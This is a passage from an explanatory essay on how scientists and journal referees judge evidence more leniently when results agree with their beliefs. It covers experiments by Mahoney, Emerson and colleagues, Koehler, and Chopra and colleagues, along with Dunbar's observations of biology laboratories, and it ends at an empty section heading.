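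Ideally, people would be just as sceptical of conclusions they like. Dawson and colleagues doubt that success on a threatening puzzle would carry over to an abstract one. They suspect that the students were reacting with disbelief and had not learned a general method for testing rules. A student who had just solved the puzzle might therefore not know to look for exceptions the next time, if she was happy to believe the rule.

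## Journal referees given the same paper with different results

Editors ask journal referees to look for faults in every paper, whatever it found, and most referees have years of practice. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, gave reasons to doubt that this protects them from lapses that psychologists have seen in students and patients. He and a colleague had compared the reasoning of 30 scientists with that of 15 relatively uneducated Protestant ministers, and the ministers used the logic of disproof almost twice as often. He then ran what was apparently the first controlled experiment on how referees judge papers.

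### Behaviourists and the effect of rewards

Mahoney chose a subject on which he could guess what the referees would like to be true. Behaviourist psychologists were promoting rewards, such as prizes for children who did their schoolwork. Critics argued that rewards backfire, because a child who wins prizes for solving puzzles may come to value the puzzles less and lose interest when the prizes stop. Almost all behaviourists denied this. Mahoney selected 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which energetically promoted behaviourist methods, and invited them to referee a short paper for a book on behaviour modification. He had made up the paper. Of the 57 people who later answered a questionnaire about the experiment, only four had been at all suspicious.

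The paper described an experiment with three groups of preschool children. For four weeks, one group could do puzzles or look at books and won toys for solving more puzzles, a second group had the same puzzles and books without prizes, and a third had neither. After a six-week break, all three groups could use the puzzles and books, with no prizes. The experiment measured how much the children who had won toys still wanted to do puzzles.

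Mahoney reversed the paper's result by swapping two labels on a graph and the matching data. In one version, the rewarded children ended up more interested than those who had simply kept their puzzles, which a behaviourist would welcome, and in the other they ended up less interested. Both versions reported a clear difference between the groups, so a general preference for clear results cannot explain why referees would prefer one of them.

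A third set of referees received only the introduction and methods and were told that the rest was still in preparation. Two more sets received ambiguous data, in which one group of children scored higher overall but was declining. One of these sets read an argument in the discussion section that rewards had done no harm, and the other read an argument that they had. An associate editor had approved the introduction and methods as good enough for the journal. Half of the references supported behaviour modification and half criticized it.

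Mahoney got 67 reviews back. The referees rated the paper on four-point scales, which he converted to scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6. For the final recommendation, 0 meant reject, 2 meant accept with major revisions, 4 meant accept with minor revisions, and 6 meant accept. The average scores were:

| | Welcome results | Unwelcome results | No results | Mixed results, welcome discussion | Mixed results, unwelcome discussion |
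|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of referees | 12 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Relevance of topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentation of data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The referees thought the topic equally relevant whichever version they read. But they rated the same methods 4.2 when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they were unwelcome. Their recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, roughly the difference between a paper that needs moderate revision and one that may be rejected. One referee of the welcome version wrote, "I find little to criticize," while a referee of the unwelcome version wrote, "There are so many problems with this paper".

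Referees who saw no results were about as generous in their recommendations as those who saw welcome ones. They rated the methods 3.4, between the other two groups' ratings. A middle rating would fit with welcome results making referees lenient and unwelcome results making them harsh, but the groups were too small to distinguish 3.4 reliably from either of the other ratings. Mahoney suggested that journals might hide results from referees, a practice now called results-blind review.

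Most of the referees who read mixed results wanted to reject the paper, and how the discussion section interpreted the data made no significant difference. The results in the graph seem to have influenced them much more than the paper's conclusions did.

Mahoney himself noticed a weakness in the ratings. Among referees who read clearly welcome or unwelcome results, the methodology rating correlated at .94 with the final recommendation, so it may have reflected little more than the referee's overall verdict on the paper.

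### An accidental test

A typing error provided better evidence. The method section said that eight children were randomly divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table showed data for 12 children, the number Mahoney had intended. He had overlooked the mistake, so he went back and counted how many referees had pointed it out.

| Version | Referees who noticed | Share |
|---|---|---|
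| Welcome results | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Unwelcome results | 10 of 14 | 71.4% |
| No results | 5 of 14 | 35.7% |
| Mixed results, welcome discussion | 7 of 13 | 53.8% |
| Mixed results, unwelcome discussion | 4 of 14 | 28.6% |

Referees can disagree about how good a method is, but this mistake was a matter of arithmetic, since eight children cannot be divided into groups of three. It was equally visible in the welcome and unwelcome versions of the paper, yet referees were almost three times as likely to report it when they had reason to dislike the results. The difference was only just statistically significant, and would not have been if one more of the 12 referees who read welcome results had reported the mistake.

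The referees who saw no results aren't a fair baseline, because they had no table showing 12 children and so had only one clue to the mistake, while everyone else had two. Of these referees, 35.7% noticed it, which is much closer to the rate for welcome results than to the rate for unwelcome ones. With a fair baseline, that would suggest that unwelcome results made referees more vigilant and welcome results hardly relaxed them. But more of the referees who saw no results would presumably have noticed the mistake with both clues, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap came from extra vigilance and how much from complacency.

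The two groups of referees who read mixed results do not fit the idea that referees look harder for mistakes in papers whose conclusions they dislike. Those whose version argued that rewards do harm should have been more suspicious, but only 28.6% of them noticed the mistake, compared with 53.8% of the other group. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, but anyone who quotes the 25% and the 71.4% as proof of bias should also mention these figures.

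Laziness doesn't explain the results. Many referees wrote several pages, one wrote almost 2,000 words, and another calculated an analysis of variance by hand on the invented data.

In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments on peer review, Boudreau regards Mahoney's study as an important precursor that showed confirmatory bias was possible but did not establish how large it is. One of his objections is that the referees hardly agreed with each other. They had predicted that their methodology ratings would agree at a level of .69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was .03. When individual referees differ that much, a group of 12 may be more lenient than a group of 14 by chance. Boudreau also describes the error as deliberate and gives the lowest detection rate as about 31%, but in Mahoney's own paper the error is accidental and the rate is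 25%.

Boudreau's other main objection is that nobody asked the referees what they believed. Mahoney inferred their views from their link to one journal, at a time when psychologists were arguing fiercely about rewards. At least one referee doesn't seem to have held the views Mahoney inferred. This referee, who had seen no results, wrote that the paper would merit publication only if the rewarded children's performance got worse, the outcome Mahoney had classed as unwelcome.

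Lord and colleagues tested both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, but Mahoney had no referees from the other side. If psychologists of every school would have been surprised that toys made children less interested in puzzles, some of the gap reflects their shared expectation.

### Surgeons and a trial that found no difference

Emerson, Warme, Wolf and colleagues published a much larger experiment in 2010. They were testing for positive-outcome bias, a preference for studies that report an effect over identical studies that report none. They invented a trial of antibiotics for patients having a joint replacement or spine surgery, in which every patient had a dose before the operation and half kept receiving antibiotics for another 24 hours. One version of the paper reported that one of the treatments worked better, and the other reported no clear difference. Science News' *Journal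 bias*, which covered an early presentation of the work, explains that surgeons were still debating which treatment to use, so either result should have interested them.

The researchers planted the same five subtle errors in both versions and sent them to reviewers for two orthopaedic journals. The reviewers knew they might receive a test paper during the year, and they could opt out, but they did not know which paper it was. Of 238 reviewers, 210 returned a review.

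EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by an association of science editors, lists three signs of bias. Reviewers were more likely to recommend publishing the version in which the trial found a difference (97.3% against 80.0% for the version in which it found none). They scored its methods section higher (8.24 against 7.53), although the section was identical in both versions. They also found fewer of the planted errors in it (an average of 0.41 per reviewer against 0.85).

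With about a hundred reviewers for each version, these results are far less likely to be flukes than Mahoney's. The reviewers also had advance warning of a test, which would normally make people more careful. But the effect on recommendations differed between the two journals. At *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% the other. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

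Seth Leopold, the surgeon who presented the findings, told Science News that a reviewer might reasonably find the no-difference paper too dull to publish, but that this should not affect the score for its methods. That seems right, but reviewers have a better excuse for finding more errors in the no-difference version. Careless measurement tends to obscure a real difference between treatments, so a trial that finds no difference gives some reason to look for carelessness. Other mistakes can create a false difference, for example when doctors diagnose infections knowing which treatment each patient received. A trial that reports a difference gives just as much reason to look for these mistakes, but the reviewers do not seem to have looked for them.

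The experiment does not show that reviewers check a paper harder when it contradicts their views, because the researchers did not classify reviewers by their views on antibiotics. A finding that another 24 hours of antibiotics makes no difference might please a surgeon who stops them after the first dose and annoy one who always prescribes the longer course. Each version presumably had reviewers of both kinds. A reviewer can also prefer positive results without caring about antibiotics, perhaps because a treatment that works is more exciting or a trial that finds nothing feels unfinished.

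Mahoney came closer to testing asymmetric scrutiny because he tried to match the results to what his referees wanted, but he had too few referees to measure it well. Emerson and colleagues had enough reviewers but tested a different preference. In both experiments, the versions of the paper contained the same errors, and reviewers reported more of them in the version they liked less.

### The same estimate with the same uncertainty

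Later experiments on null results, or findings of no effect, have mostly measured how people rate the studies that report them. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed summaries of invented studies to 480 economists, most of them experienced researchers. In one of these studies, professors had randomly given some students from low-income backgrounds $8,000 towards college. Half the economists who saw this summary read that the money had raised the share of students completing a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and the other half read that it had raised the share by 1.1 points. Both versions gave the same sample size and the same standard error (a measure of how uncertain an estimate is) of 2.9 points.

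A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. The larger estimate is compatible with a true effect of about 1 to 12 points, and the smaller one with an effect of about −5 to 7. Only the first interval excludes zero, so only that result is statistically significant. But the intervals are equally wide, so the two studies are equally precise.

The economists thought the studies with null results were 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published in a named journal. They also rated these studies 0.37 standard deviations lower in quality, and expected other researchers to rate them 0.46 standard deviations lower. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students.

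A reader can reasonably think less of a study because it found no effect. Suppose the reader is 80% sure that an effect exists and thinks the study is equally likely to be good or poor. If the effect is real, a good study will detect it 90% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. If it is not real, either kind of study will still report it 5% of the time. A good study then has a 27% chance of producing a null result, and a poor one has a 67% chance. After seeing a null result, the reader should lower the probability that the study is good from 50% to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.67), or about 29%. A reader who was only 20% sure of the effect should lower it only to about 47%.

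On this account, economists should mark down a null result less when experts had expected one. Chopra and colleagues tested this by adding an expert forecast to some of the summaries. A forecast of no effect did not significantly reduce the penalty. A forecast of a large effect increased the penalty in publication chances by 6.3 points, but did not significantly change how the economists rated the study's quality. Chopra and colleagues conclude that reasonable inference about quality is unlikely to explain their results, though these comparisons are less precise than the main one.

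They then asked 95 PhD students and early-career economists how precisely each study had estimated its main result. The standard error, which measures precision, was identical in the two versions, but these readers rated the null results 1.27 standard deviations less precise. Chopra and colleagues take this as a sign of faulty statistical reasoning. Some readers may instead have judged precision relative to the size of the estimate, since an uncertainty of 2.9 points looks large beside an estimate of 1.1 and modest beside 6.6. Even then, they would have been rating a study lower because its estimate was smaller.

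Economists who saw a p-value instead of a standard error marked down the quality of null results by a further 0.34 standard deviations. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Seeing one seems unlikely to make anyone want the scholarship to work, so part of the penalty is probably what MacCoun calls "cold" bias.

Only 3.4% of the economists Chopra and colleagues invited completed the survey, and those who did were predicting what would happen to a summary of a few sentences, not refereeing a paper.

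### Smaller effects in psychology

Elson, Huff and Utz (2020), in *Metascience on Peer Review*, tested real reviewers for a psychology conference they were organizing in 2015. They added an invented 300-word abstract to the genuine submissions. Each of 127 reviewers saw a version that reported either a significant or a nonsignificant main result and was described as either an original study or a replication.

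Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* reports that reviewers scored the version with statistically significant results about one point higher on a ten-point scale for overall recommendation. The difference was itself only just significant (p = 0.039), and Elson and colleagues thought it unlikely to have noticeably changed which abstracts the conference accepted. Whether the study was original made no difference.

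It is hard to know how far this finding applies elsewhere. Reviewers had only 300 words to read, so they may have relied more on the result, which would exaggerate the bias. But this branch of psychology was unusually concerned about publication bias, which would make the measured effect smaller. Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about problems in science and was the conference's keynote speaker, notes that the few earlier experiments of this kind generally found larger effects.

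*Publication Bias in Academic Decision-Making in Clinical Psychology* (Schiekiera, Eichel, Heßelmann and colleagues, 2025) separates whether a result is statistically significant from whether it agrees with the hypothesis. The two are easily confused, but a study can predict that a therapy will reduce anxiety and find that it significantly increases it. In four online experiments, 303 clinical-psychology researchers evaluated 16 invented abstracts that varied in both respects, judging how likely each was to be submitted, read or cited, first quickly and then after reflection.

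They rated abstracts lower when the results were nonsignificant, but not when the results contradicted the hypothesis. Schiekiera said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?* that he and his colleagues had expected inconsistency with the hypothesis to matter more, given past debates about confirmation bias.

This result counts against the idea that researchers generally prefer studies whose predictions come true. It is weaker evidence against Mahoney's conclusion, because the hypothesis belonged to the invented study, and a reader with no attachment to it has no particular reason to want it confirmed. Koehler later tested scientists who were attached to one side of a question that divided their field.

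The researchers in the 2025 experiments seldom changed their first impressions when they had time to reflect, so their preference for significant results remained. This preference forms quickly and does not seem to need the extended search for objections that Ditto and colleagues found in people who had received bad medical news.

### Finding faults and recommending publication

Journals' actual decisions look more even-handed than some of the experiments suggest. In *Publication bias in editorial decision making*, Olson, Rennie, Cook and colleagues (2002) examined what happened to real submitted manuscripts. After adjustment for the studies' characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results as for negative ones. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the data are compatible with both no bias and nearly doubled odds.

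The Association for Psychological Science cites this study and three others as evidence that editors are just as likely to accept nonsignificant results as significant ones. One of the others examined *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, whose reviewers had much preferred the positive version of the antibiotics paper.

These findings can both be true. Editors make the final decision, and they may allow for a referee's lack of enthusiasm. Authors also choose what to submit. The Association reports that scientists submit fewer nonsignificant results because they expect journals to reject them. If they submit only their best null results, those papers will be better than average and should have a higher acceptance rate than positive results, so equal rates could conceal a bias against null results. Adjusting for quality helps only as far as researchers can measure it.

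An even acceptance rate is also little evidence of how carefully reviewers checked. Reviewers of the antibiotics paper found twice as many planted errors in the no-difference version, but four out of five reviewers of that version still recommended it. An editor who looked only at recommendations would have seen that most reviewers liked each version, but not that they had examined one less critically.

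Of the experiments that gave reviewers the same study with different results, only Mahoney's and Emerson and colleagues' recorded whether referees caught a known mistake. Mahoney's referees reported the mistake 2.9 times as often when the results were unwelcome as when they were welcome. In Emerson and colleagues' experiment, reviewers reported 2.1 times as many of the planted errors when the antibiotics trial found no difference as when it found one. The later experiments used abstracts and short summaries, which had too little detail to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. They measured how people rate a study or predict its prospects, and some of their results were weak. They neither confirm nor contradict the finding that referees catch more mistakes in papers they like less.

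Referees may notice more mistakes than they report. Boudreau, discussing a different experiment, points out that the number of errors mentioned in reviews is a lower limit on the number the reviewers saw. A referee who is about to recommend a paper may let a small slip pass without comment, while one who is about to reject it has a reason to list everything. Some of the gap between versions may therefore arise when referees write their reports, even if they read the two versions with equal care. The editor is equally uninformed whether referees keep quiet about errors or never look for them, but asking them to report every error they notice would help much more in the first case.

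Referees miss most errors whatever a paper's result. Boudreau describes an experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers a manuscript about an invented migraine trial, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who replied did not mention 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones. Godlee and colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the *BMJ* had recently accepted, and reviewers reported about two on average. Hiding the authors' names or requiring reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference.

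Reviewers can miss individual errors and still reject a bad paper. Only 15 of the 203 reviewers recommended accepting the migraine trial, so most had found enough wrong with it to turn it down. A referee needs only one serious fault to reject a paper, but a reader who wants to rely on a published result needs to know about all its serious faults.

For the antibiotics paper, an average reviewer reported about 8% of the planted errors in the positive version and 17% in the no-difference version. Correcting everything one such reviewer reported would have left 92% of the errors in the positive version and 83% in the no-difference version. The reviewer caught about twice the share of errors in the no-difference version, but that version would have ended up only slightly cleaner. Being equally critical of the positive version would have been fairer, but 83% of the errors would still have remained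 in both.

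## Scientists on opposite sides of a controversy

Mahoney's referees all came from one side of the argument about rewards, so he could not find out how their opponents would have treated the same paper. Jonathan Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Texas, tested both sides of a dispute by sending a study of extrasensory perception (ESP) to parapsychologists, who investigate telepathy and similar claims, and to organized sceptics. He published the results in 1993, along with an experiment on graduate students, as *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*.

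### Beliefs made in the laboratory

The first experiment involved 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences. Koehler invented the topics, so the students had no prior opinions about them, and he led the students to hold beliefs of varying strength. They then rated research reports that agreed with those beliefs as better research than reports that disagreed. Koehler called this the agreement effect, and it was larger among students with strong beliefs.

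These students had no reputation or career at stake in the topics, so the effect does not require years of commitment to a theory. Koehler argued that some of the effect may be defensible on Bayesian grounds, since a surprising result is some evidence that a study went wrong.

According to Kaplan's *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* (2009), the gap did not come from harsh criticism of the reports that disagreed. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they agree with its findings, and become sceptical when they don't.

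Most experiments of this kind compare people who read different versions, as *Publication Bias in Academic Decision-Making in Clinical Psychology* points out. In *Bias in Evaluating Research that Confirms or Disconfirms Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman (2007) had the same people give ratings twice. Their 94 undergraduates first chose whether direct instruction or discovery learning was the more effective way to teach. They then read a one-page description of an experiment comparing the two, and rated its methods before and after learning which had worked better.

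Ratings of the methods and of the study's design went up if the result matched the student's choice and down if it did not. The students had read nothing new about the methods between ratings, so the result must have changed their minds. The shifts suggest that readers can become harsher as well as more lenient, though Masnick and Zimmerman tested only the difference between the two shifts, not each shift separately.

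They also suspect that some students had no real opinion until the questionnaire forced them to pick a side. If so, stating a prediction may be enough to make someone defend it.

### Parapsychologists and sceptics

Koehler's second experiment used a report of a ganzfeld study, a common type of telepathy experiment. A receiver relaxes with their eyes covered and steady noise in their ears, while a sender in another room concentrates on a picture or film clip. The receiver then tries to pick out what the sender was looking at, usually from four options, so someone who guesses will be right a quarter of the time.

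The parapsychology blogger Ersby (2013) gives the most detailed account of the materials in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*. Koehler took names from the mailing lists of parapsychological and sceptical organizations and wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. The response rates of 38% and 30%, respectively, imply about 74 and 39 replies.

Each scientist received one version of the report, describing a study that was either good or bad and that either found evidence of ESP or did not. The good and bad versions differed in how the researchers randomized the choice of pictures, how well they separated the sender from the receiver, and whether the judges knew the right answer. The flaws in the bad versions are real weaknesses in a telepathy experiment. For example, a receiver who can hear the sender through a wall could identify the picture without ESP. The scientists answered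 nine questions on a seven-point scale and then wrote comments.

Both camps rated the study higher when its result agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger among sceptics, but the difference between the camps was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), so it is weak evidence that sceptics are more biased than parapsychologists.

The two camps favoured opposite results, so neither a shared expectation nor a general preference for positive results can explain the effect. A shared expectation might, however, explain some of the gap in Mahoney's experiment.

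The experiment still has limitations. People who join a sceptics' organization or a parapsychological one probably care more about ESP than most scientists do, and those who answered the letter may have cared most of all. The report had four versions, so only about ten sceptics read each one. Koehler also sent a version without results to some parapsychologists but to no sceptics, so he had no neutral rating from sceptics to show whether they were too hard on positive results or too easy on negative ones.

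Bishop (2019), in *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, warns that studies of confirmation bias often use tasks far removed from real life. This criticism applies to Koehler's first experiment, which used made-up topics, but much less to the second, in which people judged the kind of study they had been arguing about for years.

### What the two camps objected to

In both of Koehler's experiments, the agreement effect was larger for general judgements, such as how good the methods were overall, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. Most of the written comments in the ESP experiment were negative, and the good studies did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the bad ones. Parapsychologists criticized both about equally, while sceptics criticized the good studies less. Ersby suggests that sceptics who had given a low score may not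 have been able to justify it in detail.

This seems to conflict with Mahoney's finding that referees were much more likely to report an arithmetical mistake when they disliked the results. But Koehler asked everyone about particular features of the study, which drew their attention to those features whether or not they liked the result, while Mahoney's referees had to notice the mistake unprompted. Disliking a result may have the most effect on whether a reader looks for problems at all.

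A small study by Kaplan gives examples of what readers find when they examine evidence closely. She interviewed ten undergraduates who had shown on a statistics exam that they understood hypothesis tests. They read about trials of a heart drug and a healthy diet, and about a real ganzfeld experiment. The ganzfeld experiment had found a statistically significant effect when senders watched film clips, but none when they looked at still pictures, so it gave both believers and disbelievers in ESP an unwelcome result.

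Nobody brought up the design of the drug or diet trials without prompting. With the ESP experiment, students generally looked for flaws, and the flaws they found depended on their beliefs. Two believers, whom Kaplan calls Hannah and Charlotte, said the researchers had used novices, whose random guesses might have diluted the results for still pictures. But if novices could only guess, they should have failed with film clips as well.

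The disbelievers mainly objected that receivers had only four options to choose from. One disbeliever, Megan, suggested 30. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the statistical test already accounts for the number of options. Someone who guesses among four options 100 times will get 25 right on average, and will get 35 or more right less than 2% of the time.

Kaplan calculated that Megan's version, with 30 options, would need about 450 trials. In that experiment, 28 correct answers, a success rate of 6%, would be as statistically convincing as the published result. Some students had said they would need success rates of between 45% and 95% to believe in ESP, so 6% would hardly have convinced them. The number of options was probably not why they doubted the study.

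Ten students are too few to show how common this is, and Kaplan did not vary the results of each study. ESP differs from heart drugs in many ways besides being harder to believe. Two of the students also said they could find nothing wrong with the ESP experiment.

### Astrology and homeopathy

Reviewers may also object to a study's subject, whatever it found. In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion*, Hergovich, Schott and Burger (2010) had psychologists rate abstracts on astrology and on accepted topics. They concluded that both the topic and the conclusion biased the ratings, which they regarded as further evidence of confirmation bias among psychologists. A reviewer who dislikes the topic of astrology may mark down even a study that finds it worthless, while one who dislikes only the conclusion will mark down just the studies that support astrology.

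Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) wrote two versions of a short report of an invented placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant, identical except for the treatment. In one version it was hydroxycitrate, which they presented as an orthodox drug, and in the other it was homeopathic sulphur. They attributed the report to a fictitious institute in Vienna. Garrow edited the *European Journal of Clinical Nutrition*, so they could send it to qualified academics on the journal's notepaper. Geoff Watts reported in *Times Higher Education* that one of Garrow's regular reviewers phoned to ask why colleagues had received nearly identical papers, but that nobody else noticed.

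The reviewers rated the homeopathic version as significantly less important. They also scored eight specific aspects of the report, including its methodology, discussion and reliability, and none of these scores differed significantly between the versions. In *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?*, Ernst says that he and his colleagues had expected reviewers to be more critical of the unconventional treatment. This expectation held for the rating of importance but not for the specific scores. Koehler had similarly found a stronger effect in general judgements than in specific ones.

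In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter responding to Ernst, Saul Green asked whether there was any scientific reason to think the unconventional treatment would work. This is a reasonable question because homeopaths often dilute a substance until almost nothing is left. A trial in which a homeopathic remedy beats a placebo is therefore more likely to be a fluke than a trial in which a drug does.

But implausibility is a better reason to doubt a result than to call it unimportant. The lowest point on the importance scale was labelled "trivial even if true", and if homeopathic sulphur did suppress appetite, that would be a far more remarkable discovery than another diet drug. The reviewers may have used the importance score to express disbelief, since the methods gave them no grounds to mark the paper down.

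Garrow was surprised that the overall difference was so small. He thought a well-conducted trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of acceptance at an orthodox journal, and that journals publish few such trials because researchers run few. The experiment tested one remedy at one journal, so it cannot settle whether he was right.

### Who sits on the panel

The sociologist Robert Merton described norms that scientists are supposed to follow. In MacCoun's summary, "disinterestedness" requires investigators to put their personal biases aside, and "organized skepticism" requires the scientific community to scrutinize new findings strictly. Koehler's parapsychologists and sceptics were not disinterested in this sense. A community that includes both camps might still meet the norm of organized skepticism, because each camp is most critical of the findings the other is inclined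 to accept.

Which findings get a thorough check therefore depends on who the reviewers are. Suppose a paper has one serious flaw. A reviewer who dislikes its conclusion has a 50% chance of reporting the flaw, and one who likes the conclusion has a 20% chance. If four reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is:

| Panel | Flaw in a finding that camp A welcomes | Flaw in a finding that camp B welcomes |
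|---|---|---|
| Four from camp A | 59% | 94% |
| Three from camp A, one from camp B | 74% | 90% |
| Two from each camp | 84% | 84% |

The rates are invented, and Koehler measured ratings, not how many errors people caught. But the table shows that a panel can be even-handed when none of its members is. The first dissenter cuts the gap from 35 percentage points to 16. In practice that dissenter may help even more, because people in the same camp tend to think of the same objections, so a fourth member of camp A would add less than the calculation assumes. Kaplan's believers and disbelievers questioned different halves of the same experiment, and a panel made up entirely of either group would probably have questioned only one half.

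The benefit depends on what the editor does with the reviews. An editor who checks whether each criticism is right will learn about the flaw from a single dissenter, but one who counts recommendations will see three votes to one and may publish the paper anyway. If any reviewer can veto a paper, a mixed panel may block every paper on a divisive subject, including the sound ones.

An editor who wants a mixed panel also has to know what each reviewer believes, which Mahoney could only guess. Researchers at ten laboratories repeated a well-known ESP experiment with 2,115 participants, who guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, no better than chance. All the key investigators filled in a questionnaire on how far they believed in the paranormal. Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, considers the questionnaire an important step but notes that people's reports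 of their own beliefs are often biased. He suggests also looking at how much evidence a scientist has published for each side. A publication record is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, though it partly reflects what journals were willing to print.

In many fields, one camp is much larger than the other. If 90% of reviewers share a view, about two-thirds of randomly chosen panels of four will include nobody who disagrees. The imbalance can grow. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) argues that confirmation bias, censorship and self-censorship can discourage challenges to the prevailing view and create a false consensus, which then discourages dissent further. Editors also tend to choose reviewers from among published authors, so people whose work reviewers reject are less likely to become reviewers.

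Sometimes, however, a large majority agrees because the evidence is good. Giving half the seats on every panel to believers in telepathy would make their view look much better supported than it is. An editor can avoid this by asking the minority to look for errors without giving them half the votes on whether to publish. Megan's complaint about the four options was mistaken, and an editor with some statistical training could have dismissed it in a few minutes. The editor would have much more trouble discovering a flaw that nobody on the panel wanted to look for.

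## Working laboratories and the unexpected result

Before a referee sees a paper, the scientists who wrote it have decided, usually in private, which results to believe, repeat or drop. In 1991 and 1992 the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, then at McGill University, sat in on four biology laboratories for a year and recorded how the scientists there made these decisions.

### A year of laboratory meetings

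In *How scientists think*, Dunbar says he approached six scientists known for inventive work at a major American university. All six agreed, and he picked the four whose projects suited him best. The Varsity, a Toronto student newspaper, identifies the university as Stanford. The largest laboratory studied the immune system and had 31 members besides its head. The others worked on bacteria, parasites and HIV. Dunbar could attend any meeting, interview anyone, and read grant proposals and drafts of papers.

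At each laboratory's weekly meeting, a member presented recent results and took questions. Dunbar found these meetings more informative than notebooks, papers or interviews, because scientists often couldn't remember how an idea had developed. He recorded the meetings and interviewed presenters before and after their talks. Transcribers with a background in molecular biology typed up the recordings. Coders then divided the transcripts into statements of about a clause each, labelled the kind of reasoning in each statement, and classified each result by whether it matched the presenter's prediction.

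Some presenters already knew their results when they said what they had predicted. People tend to remember having expected what happened, so the coders may have counted too few surprises.

In *["On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories]* (1997), Dunbar reports that scientists had forgotten key steps in their own reasoning as little as two days after a meeting, and were very surprised when they saw the transcripts. So a researcher who sincerely says she checks all her results equally carefully may be wrong.

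### Blaming the method first

Fugelsang, Stein, Green and Dunbar (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 of the recorded meetings, four from each of three molecular biology laboratories. The meetings covered 165 experiments with 417 results, more than half of which contradicted the scientists' predictions.

| What happened | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Result contradicted the prediction | 223 of 417 |
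| Scientists first blamed the method | 196 of 223 |
| Scientists first offered a theoretical explanation | 27 of 223 |
| Scientists followed up the surprise | 154 of 223 |
| The surprise appeared again | 84 of 154 |
| Scientists now offered a theoretical explanation | 51 of 84 |
| Scientists still blamed the method | 33 of 84 |

When a result matched the prediction, the scientists usually went on to the next experiment they had planned. When it didn't, they looked for a cause, and in 88% of cases they first suspected a fault in the method, such as the wrong incubation temperature. They then repeated most of these experiments, changed the method, or looked at similar control conditions in other experiments. If the unexpected result recurred, they became much more willing to reconsider the theory, and the share of theoretical explanations rose from 12% to 61%.

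One interpretation is that the scientists were protecting their theories. Why Evolution Is True's *Worries grow about repeatability of scientific studies* (2015) quotes a passage in which Nuzzo uses the 88% figure as an example of "asymmetric attention". Dunbar has described the behaviour in similar terms. In a *Wired* article that Foresight Institute's *Learning from science* quotes, he says of the scientists, "It's as if they didn't want to believe it." He adds that they sometimes dropped an anomaly even after it had appeared several times.

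In interviews after the meetings, the scientists gave a more practical explanation, indicating that they suspected the method because they knew how often experiments go wrong for technical reasons. Baker and Dunbar (1996), in *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science*, studied how members of an immunology laboratory designed an experiment, and likewise concluded that the constant threat of error was the reason for many of their strategies. Someone who revised a theory after every odd result would often be changing it to fit a technical error, such as a contaminated sample.

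The follow-up experiments give some support to both readings. Of the 154 surprises the scientists followed up, 70 did not appear again, which suggests that they were often right to suspect the method. But they later explained at least 24 of the surprises they had first blamed on the method with a theory, since they had explained only 27 that way at the start. These figures record the scientists' conclusions, which may have been wrong. A real effect can also fail to reappear because of a mistake in the second experiment.

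Blaming the method does little harm if someone then tests whether the method was at fault. The scientists did this for about seven surprises in ten. They did not follow up the other 69, although they had blamed the method for at least 42 of them. Some of those surprises may have been too trivial to follow up, but the published counts do not separate them from the rest.

### The red pill

Fugelsang and colleagues looked for the same sequence in an experiment in which 32 students judged whether a red pill made patients happy. In one version, the students read that the pill kept more serotonin, a chemical linked to mood, available in the brain. In another, they read that it stopped the growth of a bacterium with no direct link to happiness. A third version did not explain how the pill worked.

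Students then saw patients one at a time, each of whom had taken a red or a blue pill and was either happy or not. The strength of the evidence was

ΔP = P(happy, given red pill) − P(happy, given blue pill)

It was 0.7 in the strong data and 0.3 in the weak data. After every ten patients, students rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the red pill caused happiness.

Students' ratings were 2.03 points higher for strong data than for weak data when the pill had a plausible way of working, but only 1.27 points higher when it had an implausible one. They were discounting strong evidence for a pill they thought shouldn't work. This effect of plausibility was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients, but not after 40. There were too few students to establish that the effect had disappeared, but the result fits what happened in the laboratories, where repeated surprises persuaded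 the scientists.

The students resisted some surprises more than others. They accepted after only a few patients that a pill they expected to work had a weak effect, but they needed more patients to accept that an implausible pill worked. Nothing in the experiment gave them a reason to want either answer, so their doubts presumably came from what they had read about the pill.

### How much discussion a surprise receives

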